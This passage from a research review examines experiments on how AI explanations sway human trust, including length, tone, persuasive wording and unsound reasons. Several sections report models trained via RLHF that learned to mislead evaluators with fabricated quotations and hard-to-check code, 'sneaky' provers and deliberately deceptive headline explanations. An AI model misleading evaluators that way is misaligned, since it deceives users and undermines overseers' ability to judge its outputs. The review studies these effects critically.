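In a second exploratory analysis, people took longer to decide after extreme explanations. The text appeared word by word, but timing began only once it was complete, so waiting for the text doesn't explain the delay. People may have been rereading the text or puzzling over it. Response times varied widely, and the experiment can't show why people took longer.

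These results weaken the claim that more persuasive explanations are more misleading, at least if "persuasive" describes a style. The three sets of explanations differed in persuasive language, as measured by text-analysis programs, but people did not follow the advice more as the rhetoric grew stronger. If "persuasive" instead means that an explanation gets people to agree, a more persuasive explanation of wrong advice misleads more people by definition. Reliance differed significantly only between a neutral explanation and none. No group saw an empty explanation, so it is unclear whether people responded to the content of the neutral explanations or just to being given one.

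All the explanations supported predictions that GPT-4o had actually made. Experiments on news headlines instead test explanations that a model writes deliberately to support a false verdict. GPT-4o is also now an old model. Marusich and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found broadly similar differences in style, but did not show those texts to participants.

### Length

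Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of explanations. They had 179 people each estimate, for 40 questions, the probability that a language model's answer was correct. The questions were either academic multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, or trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version, about nine words long, stated only the answer and how sure the model was.

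Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer. The data were 25 times more likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect on confidence than if they did not, and the evidence that short explanations raised confidence more than no explanation was stronger still.

To measure discernment, Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a person gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.50 and perfect judgement scores 1. People averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one. In the signal-detection model, these scores correspond to d′ values of roughly 0.14 and 0.25, so in both cases people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, scored between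 0.75 and 0.78.

The researchers obtained the short explanations by telling the models to use as few words as possible, so the long ones contained more reasoning as well as more words. The extra reasoning, rather than the length itself, may have raised confidence. Participants were also poorly equipped to check that reasoning. When they rejected a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their own choice was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. An expert might find more mistakes in a longer explanation, but this experiment could not test that.

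### Tone

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how certain the explanations sounded. Each began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever probability the model had assigned to its answer. These phrases strongly affected people's estimates.

That responsiveness can help people if the phrases carry information. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the responses whose stated certainty matched the model's internal probability. With these responses, people told right answers from wrong ones better than with the models' ordinary explanations. A confident tone is therefore misleading mainly when a model uses it regardless of how likely it is to be right. Even with matched phrases, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate.

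Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether tone affects how well people notice flaws in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 crowd workers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, the model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Half of the verdicts matched the label in an existing data set and half contradicted it. The labels reflect a consensus of human annotators, so a "wrong" verdict is one that most annotators would reject, not a factual mistake.

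The researchers started with reasoning they had checked for errors. They left some of it intact, and in the rest they removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They separately changed the tone by substituting words. The hedged version used words like "might" and "perhaps", the neutral one "likely" and "suggests", and the confident one "definitely" and "without doubt". Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

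| | Hedged | Neutral | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an error | 50.4% | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Agreement with the verdict | 3.70 | 3.85 | 3.78 |
| Trust in the system | 2.56 | 2.70 | 2.70 |

Tone had a statistically significant effect on error reports (p < 0.05) but not on agreement or trust. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny.

However, the error percentages for tone seem to include reasoning with no inserted error. People reported an error in about 58% of flawed items, averaged across the three kinds of flaw, and in 15.5% of intact ones. All three figures for tone are well below 58%, which makes sense only if they include intact items. Some of the drop with confident wording may therefore reflect fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. In signal-detection terms, people may have become more reluctant to report errors without becoming worse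 at spotting them. The drop was largest for missing steps, which suggests that people also overlooked some real errors, but the overall percentages cannot separate the two effects.

The verdict affected error reports much more than tone did:

| Share who reported an error | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Intact reasoning | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
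| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People reported errors more often when the verdict was wrong, even if the reasoning was intact. Some probably assumed the reasoning was flawed because they disagreed with the verdict. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who missed the error agreed with the verdict more than those who reported one (4.08 against 3.30), but missing the error may not be why they agreed. They may equally have stopped looking for errors because they agreed with the verdict.

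Tone strongly affected people's confidence in the answers to Steyvers and colleagues' questions but not their agreement with the moral verdicts in Park and colleagues' study. Differences between the studies may explain this. People often have their own view of a moral situation, while most participants knew too little to answer the academic questions on their own. Steyvers and colleagues also stated certainty about the answer in the opening words, and each person saw all three levels of certainty over 40 questions. Park and colleagues scattered the cues through the reasoning and showed each person only one item, with nothing to compare it to.

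Park and colleagues also checked how often six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used such wording in unedited reasoning. Words expressing certainty appeared in roughly 35–50% of outputs and hedges in 24–48%. Some prompts asked for a level of certainty, so these figures may not describe ordinary use.

### Training on human approval

Explanations can become more persuasive without anyone asking for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, people rate a language model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that look right, this training can reward the language model for making its wrong answers more convincing.

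Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In the first, a small version of Meta's Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, another small model wrote programs, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

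For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on users' preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

| | Questions, judged arguments | Questions, Chatbot Arena | Programming |
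|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval of all outputs | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Approval of wrong outputs | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. With the Chatbot Arena reward it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result.

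The last row of the table is the false-positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated only for items that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Each question had two options, so the wrong answer was the same both times, and for the questions this row shows the effect of a new argument for the same wrong advice. For programming, the advice itself changed, because the program was the answer.

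The first two rows indicate whether evaluators simply became more willing to approve. Approving one more wrong output adds one approval and one error. Approving one fewer right output removes one approval and also adds an error. If correctness stayed constant, then

change in approvals of wrong outputs = ½ (change in approval + change in errors)

change in approvals of right outputs = ½ (change in approval − change in errors)

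For every 100 programs, evaluators approved about 14 more wrong ones and no more right ones. On the questions, they approved about eight more wrong answers and one more right one with the Chatbot Arena reward. With the other reward, they approved about 11 more wrong answers and five fewer right ones. If evaluators had become more willing to agree, they would have approved more right outputs too, so these figures suggest they became less discerning.

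Lack of effort does not seem to explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for true correctness, approval of wrong outputs rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

On a question about the economics of open-access journals, the model gave a general argument for the wrong answer before RLHF. Afterwards it supported the same answer with fabricated quotations full of statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The model's programs misled people differently, by becoming harder to read after RLHF. Evaluators therefore relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test an evaluator wrote but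 only 27% of the full set. The version from before RLHF passed 58% of the full set but often failed an evaluator's first test.

### A challenge to the training result

The experiment's main weakness is how Wen and colleagues trained the models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each passage to a small fraction of its length during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the text that remained. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the source. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

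They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward and full passages, this time using a newer model, Llama 3.1, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounted for much of the improvement. The programming experiment had a milder version of this flaw, with about 30% of the problem descriptions cut short.

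Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators can't check everything either. Chandna's group objects that the paper never mentions this. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strongly ordinary RLHF creates that incentive.

The human results still hold despite the criticism, because evaluators had the full passage and approved more wrong answers after reading the new arguments. But the experiment is much weaker evidence that a competently trained model would write such arguments. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. Their corrected model gave fewer wrong answers, but the remaining ones may still have been convincing.

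### Later tests

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave top ratings more often, while responses contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. This fits Wen and colleagues' account, but the comparison does not show whether people accepted more wrong answers.

Training can also make explanations easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained OpenAI models on school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct final answers, people with limited time found the solutions hard to evaluate. They then trained a small model to predict whether solutions were correct, and a larger model to convince the small one. The larger model earned rewards for convincing it of correct solutions in a "helpful" role and of wrong solutions in a "sneaky"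 role. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately.

The helpful solutions were correct less often than those of a model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss of accuracy by having a second model rewrite finished solutions to make them easier to check. It leaves human evaluation of the rewritten solutions to future work.

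A more recent experiment with people used DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed the model's answers to problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam to 125 high-school graduates, 25 in each condition. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

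| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Explanation for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

According to the abstract, reasoning and one-sided explanations made people accept answers regardless of whether they were correct. But most of the increase was for right answers. With full reasoning, people accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often than with the answer alone, and wrong answers only two points more often. The paper's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest for the answer alone (47%). Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The experiment did not vary how the model was trained, so it is not a replication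 of Wen and colleagues' work, but it suggests that written reasoning from a newer model can help people recognise right answers even when they can't solve the problem themselves.

### Which change was fluency

People often blame misleading explanations on the fluency of language models. Fluency is how easily a reader can take in a text, apart from what the text claims or how certain it sounds. The experiments varied other things:

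| | What the researchers varied | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Marusich and colleagues | Persuasive language | How the explanation interpreted the facts |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Length | The amount of reasoning |
| Park and colleagues | Expressed certainty | Little, by design |
| Wen and colleagues | Training | Evidence, consistency and, for programs, the answer itself |

Marusich and colleagues kept reading level roughly constant, so easier reading probably doesn't explain their results. A long explanation isn't necessarily easier to read than a short one, and "definitely" is no easier to read than "perhaps".

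The arguments in Wen and colleagues' question task come closest to being more fluent. Before RLHF, some arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, they were more consistent, but they also contained more convincing fabricated evidence, which may have mattered more than how smoothly they read. The programs became less readable after RLHF and still misled more people. To measure the effect of fluency, researchers would have to give people the same claims in smooth and in clumsy prose, with the same length and stated certainty.

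## Wrong explanations attached to right advice

An AI can give the right answer and a bad reason for it. Most experiments on explained advice can't show how the bad reason affects people's decisions, because the explanation changes along with the advice. In Bansal and colleagues' law-exam task, for example, every right answer came with a sound explanation and every wrong answer with an unsound one. If people do worse when the AI is wrong, the cause could be the advice, the explanation or both. Researchers have to keep the advice right and change only the explanation to isolate its effect.

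Bad reasons for right advice can do harm in three ways. In the earlier example, an AI correctly calls 91 "not prime" but explains that 3 divides it. Someone who checks the division may decide that the AI is unreliable and answer "prime", which is *rejecting right advice*. Someone else may believe the explanation and answer "not prime", which is *accepting right advice for a bad reason*. If the second person later tries to share 91 sweets equally among three children, they are *carrying the bad reason to a new case*. Only the person who answered "prime" loses a mark on the original question. Researchers have to ask people for their reasons to find the false belief, and test them on new cases without the AI to find out whether it spreads.

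Which harm occurs probably depends on how visible the error is. People are more likely to reject the right advice if they notice something odd about the explanation, and more likely to pick up a false belief if they don't.

### Birds and mismatched photographs

In their 2024 study of explainable AI (XAI), *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues tested all four combinations of right or wrong advice and correct or incorrect explanations. They recruited 136 people through birdwatching and conservation groups and an online platform for paid participants. Using a short identification test, they classed 83 participants as experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 as novices, who averaged 39%.

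Each person identified the birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer and an explanation. Three photographs came from each combination of right or wrong answer and right or wrong explanation, so the AI was right on half of them. It was right on 86% of the 1,864 photographs the researchers chose from.

About half the participants read a one-sentence description of the bird, for instance that it had a yellow belly, black stripes on its breast and a grey head. The others saw, without species names, the three photographs in the AI's training data that a program rated most similar. A sentence counted as incorrect if it contradicted a field guide's description of the species the AI named, for example by giving a cerulean warbler a grey head. A set of photographs counted as incorrect if at least two of the three showed another species. In one case the AI correctly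 recognised a Nashville warbler, but the photographs showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart.

The mismatched photographs led people to reject right advice. Novices whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's right answer 26 percentage points less often with mismatched photographs than with matching ones (p = 0.01). The difference for experts was 16 points, but the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.10). Novices switched only three points less often with incorrect sentences than with correct ones (p = 0.68).

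The contrast may arise because novices can see that three photographed birds look different from one another, but can't tell that a detail in a sentence is false if they don't know the species. Many of the sentences were also so general that they fitted several species. In 90% of the incorrect sets attached to right advice, the three photographs showed more than one species. One participant wanted the AI to sound sure of itself only "when all of the reference pictures match up". Still, Morrison and colleagues caution against comparing the two formats directly, because the formats contain different information.

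When the AI's advice was wrong, experts who had started with the right species kept it 57% of the time if the photographs were mismatched, but only 29% of the time if all three showed the species the AI had named. Matching photographs therefore made experts more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

This result also depends on what "correct" means in the experiment. Morrison and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if it fitted the species the AI named. This is close to the definition of a sound explanation when the advice is right, but it can be nearly the opposite when the advice is wrong. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, and the three photographs in its explanation all showed Tennessee warblers. The explanation counted as incorrect, although it supported the true answer and would have given an expert who had already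 chosen "Tennessee warbler" good reason to keep that answer.

Morrison and colleagues combine the effects into a measure that they call Deception of Reliance (DoR). It uses RAIR (for switching to right advice) and RSR (for resisting wrong advice). With C for correct explanations and I for incorrect ones,

DoR = √[(RAIR_C − RAIR_I)² + (RSR_C − RSR_I)²]

For experts who saw photographs, the deception score is √(0.16² + 0.28²) = 0.32. Squaring removes the signs, so the score adds a harm (experts followed right advice less often) to a benefit (they resisted wrong advice more often). An incorrect explanation that only helped people would still get a high score. The two differences are more informative separately.

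Novices depended heavily on the AI. The reported gains imply that they identified 6–8% of the birds alone and 43–46% after seeing its advice. When the AI explained its advice with photographs, their final accuracy was 49% if the explanations were correct and 37% if they were incorrect. When it used sentences, the figures were 49% and 43%. Experts scored 46–48% alone and 55–57% with the AI. This was complementary performance, since they did better with the AI than either did alone, but the researchers had set the AI's accuracy at 50%.

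The researchers also varied the wording of both kinds of explanation, using assertive words ("definitely", "clearly"), tentative ones ("might be", "appears to be") or neither. Wording had no detectable effect on RAIR or RSR (p > 0.5 in all four tests), but each person saw only one bird per tone in each combination, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Park and colleagues also found that tone did not change agreement with moral verdicts.

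### Thinking in words or pictures

*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reports the same number of participants, the same split into experts and novices and the same test scores as the bird experiment. It therefore appears to be a further analysis of that experiment and can't count as a replication. It adds a questionnaire on cognitive style, meaning whether people prefer to take in information as words or pictures.

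People with a more visual style switched to right advice more often (p = 0.02) but kept their own right answers less often when the advice was wrong (p = 0.049). They seem to have been more willing to agree with the AI, not better at judging its advice. The effect of explanation type also depended on verbal style (p = 0.04). More verbal people did better with sentences, and less verbal people did better with photographs.

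Neither style measurably changed the effect of incorrect explanations in the main analysis. In an analysis of smaller groups, people with a verbal style seemed to suffer most from incorrect sentences. Their accuracy was 51% with incorrect sentences and 64% with correct ones. But the percentages are consistent with a group of 16 people, and the paper tests 18 hypotheses, so some differences are likely to arise by chance. The researchers acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how well anyone can define and measure cognitive styles.

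The same analysis found no significant effect of explanation correctness on final accuracy. Incorrect explanations led people to reject some right advice and some wrong advice, and these effects could have offset each other.

### Logic puzzles and the "XAI halo effect"

In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues asked 22 master's students in AI to solve 19 fairly hard logic puzzles, each with four possible answers. A mock-up of ChatGPT suggested an answer to each puzzle and explained it. It answered 13 puzzles correctly, with good explanations for seven and misleading ones for six. The other six answers were wrong, and all had misleading explanations. The researchers put nine of the right answers first to build trust.

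In one puzzle, students had to pick the word that did not belong. The correct answer was "flowers", because the other words were all names of flowers. The AI chose it, but its explanation was that the other words were colours.

When the AI was right, students' final answers were less accurate with misleading explanations than with good ones (p < 0.001). A randomly chosen score with good explanations would be higher than one with misleading explanations about 79% of the time. Students who erred chose a wrong answer after the AI had given them the right one. The explanation may have fooled them, or they may have seen that it was bad and wrongly concluded that the answer was bad too.

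Cabitza and colleagues define the XAI halo effect as people discarding correct advice because a bad explanation makes them wary of it. In a halo effect, people's impression of one quality affects their judgment of another, as when they assume that a well-dressed speaker must be competent.

But the abstract and discussion also give a different account, in which students were satisfied with the explanation, did not check the advice and never suspected that they "had followed a wrong suggestion". This can't explain the lower accuracy, because the suggestion was right. A student who believed the claim about colours and followed the AI would have had a false reason for answering "flowers", but it would still have been the correct answer.

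The researchers infer that students noticed nothing wrong because the students' confidence, rated from 1 to 4, was not significantly lower with misleading explanations (p = 0.086). However, a student who spots a bad explanation and chooses another answer may feel just as confident in that answer. With only 22 students, the experiment could also have missed a modest drop in confidence. The researchers also found that students stuck to their initial decisions more after misleading explanations, which fits distrust better than uncritical acceptance.

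Distrusting advice because of a bad explanation can be a sensible policy, even though it sometimes leads to mistakes. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. It gives unsound explanations for eight of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. A person who can recognise unsound explanations should reject all 20 of these answers, because 12 of them are wrong. An experiment that scored only the eight right answers would count the person's mistakes and leave out the errors the policy avoided.

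Cabitza and colleagues' puzzles had a similar pattern. The AI was right on all seven puzzles with good explanations but on only six of the 12 with misleading ones. In a related study, people without the AI got slightly more than half of their answers wrong, so an AI answer with a misleading explanation was only about as reliable as a typical student's own answer. In the bird experiment, by contrast, incorrect explanations were equally common with right and wrong advice, so an incorrect explanation was not evidence that the advice was wrong. The participants got no feedback from which they could have learned this.

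The puzzle experiment has other weaknesses. The good and misleading explanations belonged to different puzzles, which may have differed in difficulty. According to the researchers, the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier, so the true effect may be larger. They also report that misleading explanations harmed weaker students more (p = 0.04), but this compares only the top and bottom quarters, about five or six people each. They seem to have sorted students by their accuracy on the same puzzles, which can exaggerate such differences. No group saw advice alone, so it is unclear whether misleading explanations lowered accuracy or good ones raised it.

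### Learning from an AI that is right for the wrong reasons

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, included a group with advice alone and tested what people learned. They had 160 people in the United States classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone first read a correct description of each style and classified six buildings alone. They then classified 12 more in one of four groups of 40, which received no AI help, advice alone, advice with a sound explanation or advice with an unsound one. Finally, everyone classified six new buildings alone and described each style in their own words.

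The advice was always right. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both the sound and the unsound explanations, and the unsound ones attributed features of the other two styles to the building's style. These explanations mentioned things visible in the photograph, so people could not spot the error just by looking at the building, but they could reopen the correct descriptions while working with the AI.

| | No AI | Advice alone | Sound explanation | Unsound explanation |
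|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 54% | 52% | 59% | 52% |
| Accuracy with the support | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy afterwards, alone | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Score for describing the styles | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

The first row is calculated from the reported gains. Guessing would score 33%.

Anyone who copied the AI would have scored 100%, so the second row shows how often people rejected right advice. They did so 14% of the time with unsound explanations, 12% with advice alone and 7.5% with sound explanations. The difference between unsound and sound explanations was significant (p = 0.02), but the difference between unsound explanations and advice alone was not (p = 0.29). Sound explanations seem to have helped people more than unsound ones hurt them. Without the advice-alone group, the whole 6.5-point gap between sound and unsound explanations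 would have looked like harm from the unsound ones.

The abstract reports that unsound explanations impaired people's "procedural knowledge", meaning their ability to do the task themselves. The test without the AI gives little support for this. People who had seen unsound explanations scored nine points lower than those who had seen sound ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085), and they had already been about seven points behind before the AI appeared. Accuracy rose by 11.2 points with unsound explanations, 13.7 with sound ones and 13.8 with advice alone. The 2.5-point difference between unsound and sound explanations is about a seventh of a building per person. The researchers acknowledge that their prediction of poorer performance afterwards did not hold.

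They base the claim partly on the drop in accuracy once the AI was gone, which was largest in the group with unsound explanations. But people could copy right answers from the AI, so their scores would have fallen without it even if they had forgotten nothing. The drop was also almost the same after unsound explanations (22.7 points) as after advice alone (22.5 points).

People probably learned something about the three styles from the advice itself, which correctly labelled twelve buildings, regardless of the accompanying text. They may recognise a style by its overall look without being able to list its features.

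People's written descriptions of the styles are better evidence that they accepted right advice for bad reasons. ChatGPT scored the descriptions against the correct ones, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. People scored 54.6% after unsound explanations and 62.4% after advice alone (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). Scores after unsound explanations did not differ significantly from those after sound explanations (p = 0.10) or no AI (p = 0.24). Yet people who saw unsound explanations took 86% of the right advice and became better at the task. Spitzer and colleagues compare them to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it.

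The unsound explanations could also have hurt people's performance on the six new buildings. They mixed up the features of the three styles, so anyone who applied them consistently would have confused one style with another. But people who saw them did only two points worse on these buildings than the group with advice alone. The margin of error on that difference is about 11 points in either direction, so the experiment found no serious harm but can't rule it out.

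### The comparison with false memories

Spitzer and colleagues call their result a misinformation effect, after a finding in memory research. In experiments in the 1970s, Elizabeth Loftus and others showed people an event, such as a car accident, and then gave them a false detail about it, often in the wording of a question. Some people later remembered the false detail as something they had seen.

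The building experiment followed a similar order. People read correct descriptions, then saw false information from a source that was supposed to help them, and finally wrote down what they knew. As expected from the analogy, they wrote worse descriptions than people who had not seen the false information.

However, memory researchers check whether people later report the specific false detail. An overall score doesn't show whether someone repeated a false feature or became confused and wrote something vague. A direct test would count how often people mentioned features they could have got only from the unsound explanations. The researchers collected written answers that would allow this count, but they based their analysis on the overall scores.

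The tasks also differ. A witness sees an event only once, while participants in the building experiment could reread the correct descriptions. Each new building also came with a correct label, which might have weakened a false idea about its style. This may be why their accuracy didn't fall even though their descriptions got worse.

Spitzer and colleagues also cite research showing that false information can continue to influence people after someone corrects it. Their experiment can't show whether this happens with AI explanations, because nobody corrected the false ones and sessions averaged about 15 minutes. The researchers suggest that longer exposure could entrench misunderstandings. But it could also give people more chances to notice that the reasons don't fit the answers.

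### Wrong about the case or wrong about the model

The unsound explanations of birds, puzzles and buildings were wrong about the thing being judged. Whether an explanation is unfaithful, meaning wrong about how the model reached its answer, is a separate question. GPT-4o was instructed to write its unsound explanations of buildings, so they did not describe how it had recognised the style. In the puzzle experiment, the researchers had prepared all the answers and explanations in advance, so there was no model for the explanations to be faithful to.

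The two kinds of error matter for different purposes. A birdwatcher who wants to learn about cerulean warblers needs to know whether they have grey heads. An engineer who wants to predict when a classifier will fail needs to know what it responds to, even if that has nothing to do with birds. When the classifier that relies on snow correctly labels a wolf, a heat map highlighting the snow might lead someone to reject the right answer, while one highlighting the animal's face would look more plausible but hide the classifier's reliance on snow.

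Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, studied explanations that misdescribe how the model decided, and tested several degrees of error instead of only correct and incorrect explanations. Two hundred people looked at line graphs and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each one in class A or class B. A highlighted stretch of the graph was supposed to show what the AI had based its decision on. The researchers had invented both the graphs and the AI, so they knew which stretch mattered, and participants had no outside knowledge to use.

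Four groups of about 50 people each saw a different level of overlap between the highlighting and the true stretch: 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 graphs, learning the AI's decision after each one, and then predicted its decisions on 20 more without feedback. The experiment measured how well they understood the AI, not how much they relied on it, because they never had to accept or reject advice.

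People predicted the AI's decisions less accurately with 70% or 55% overlap than with 100%. An explanation can therefore do harm even when most of its highlighting is in the right place, as it was at 70%. Accuracy did not fall further between 70% and 55%, so there may be a threshold below which extra errors make no difference, but the experiment can't show where it lies. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so it doesn't show that small errors are harmless. No group saw highlighting entirely in the wrong place, which might have done more harm than 55% overlap.

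Participants were also split in a way the averages don't show. When the highlighting was less correct, fewer people predicted well, rather than everyone doing slightly worse. Even when it was fully correct, only some participants did much better than chance. An explanation that lets one person work out the rule can therefore be useless to another.

As with the buildings, some people gave right answers without being able to give the right reasons. They predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what pattern the AI had used. Participants' own ratings correlated with accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, so asking users whether an explanation makes sense to them may be least reliable when the explanation is flawed.

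## Deceptive explanations of true and false news headlines

Spitzer and colleagues kept the advice correct and changed only the explanation. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested wrong advice about news headlines, comparing a wrong verdict alone with the same verdict plus an argument for it. They call an explanation deceptive if it argues that a true headline is false or that a false one is true.

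The 589 participants, all from the United States, each judged 20 headlines, mostly about politics, for a total of 11,780 judgements. They rated each headline from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw an AI's feedback and could then change their rating. For 289 participants, the feedback was only a verdict, such as "This is FALSE", while the other 300 also saw a reason for each verdict. About half of the feedback was wrong, and participants learned only at the end that some of it had been deceptive.

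### How the researchers made the explanations

The explanations came from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers showed it 12 examples from the reports of PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site. They then gave it a headline and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...". For any headline, one of the two openings was wrong, so they could get deceptive explanations without telling the model to lie.

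The researchers generated five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines. A program ranked these, favouring explanations that were close in meaning to the headline and repeated few words. After instruction from a professional fact-checker, the researchers checked whether the top-ranked explanations were true. They also broke each one into premises and a conclusion to check its logical validity. They then dropped some items to balance the set, which left 28 headlines, 11 false and 17 true, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The honest and deceptive explanations did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

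One false headline reported that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and then delete it. The deceptive explanation called the headline true and said that Musk, a billionaire who made his fortune in technology, had offered to buy the company. The honest explanation called it false and said that Musk had nothing to do with the parody website DeleteFacebook.com.

The honest explanation is the weaker argument here, because Musk could have made an offer regardless of who ran the website. The researchers classed half of the honest explanations, including this one, as logically invalid. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists all the texts, and some of the honest explanations contain factual errors. One supports a headline about President Biden's falling approval ratings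 by citing a poll on the vice president. "Honest" in this experiment therefore means that the verdict is right, and many honest explanations were unsound.

### What the explanations added

According to the paper's text, wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

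The regression table in the appendix doesn't support that reading. Only the 0.71 is a simple difference between two averages. The other three figures are interaction terms, which give the amount by which one effect changes when another condition changes. To find the average rating in any condition, one has to add up all the terms that apply to it. For a true headline with a bare wrong verdict, the sum is

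1.68 (false headline, right verdict) + 1.94 (headline is true) + 0.71 (verdict is wrong) − 1.72 (both) = 2.61

The same method gives the other averages:

| | False headlines | True headlines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict alone | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Right verdict, explained | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
| Wrong verdict alone | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
| Wrong verdict, explained | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

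A wrong verdict without an explanation lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01 points, not 1.72, compared with a correct verdict. Adding an explanation to a wrong verdict moved belief another 0.25 points in the wrong direction for both true and false headlines.

The interaction terms for true headlines describe the last column, which measures discernment. Wrong verdicts without explanations shrank the gap between true and false headlines by 1.72 points. Explanations widened this gap by 0.22 points when the verdict was right and narrowed it by 0.50 when the verdict was wrong, and the 0.72 combines these two effects.

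The paper's main finding still holds after the correction, although the effect is smaller than it appears from the text. People still believed true headlines slightly more than false ones when the AI gave a wrong verdict without an explanation, but they believed the false ones more when it explained the wrong verdict. Most of the harm came from the verdict itself. Switching from a right verdict to a wrong one moved belief by 0.71 or 1.01 points, three or four times as much as adding an explanation did. The paper reports significant interaction terms (p = 0.009 and p = 0.0001) but gives no test for the two differences of 0.25.

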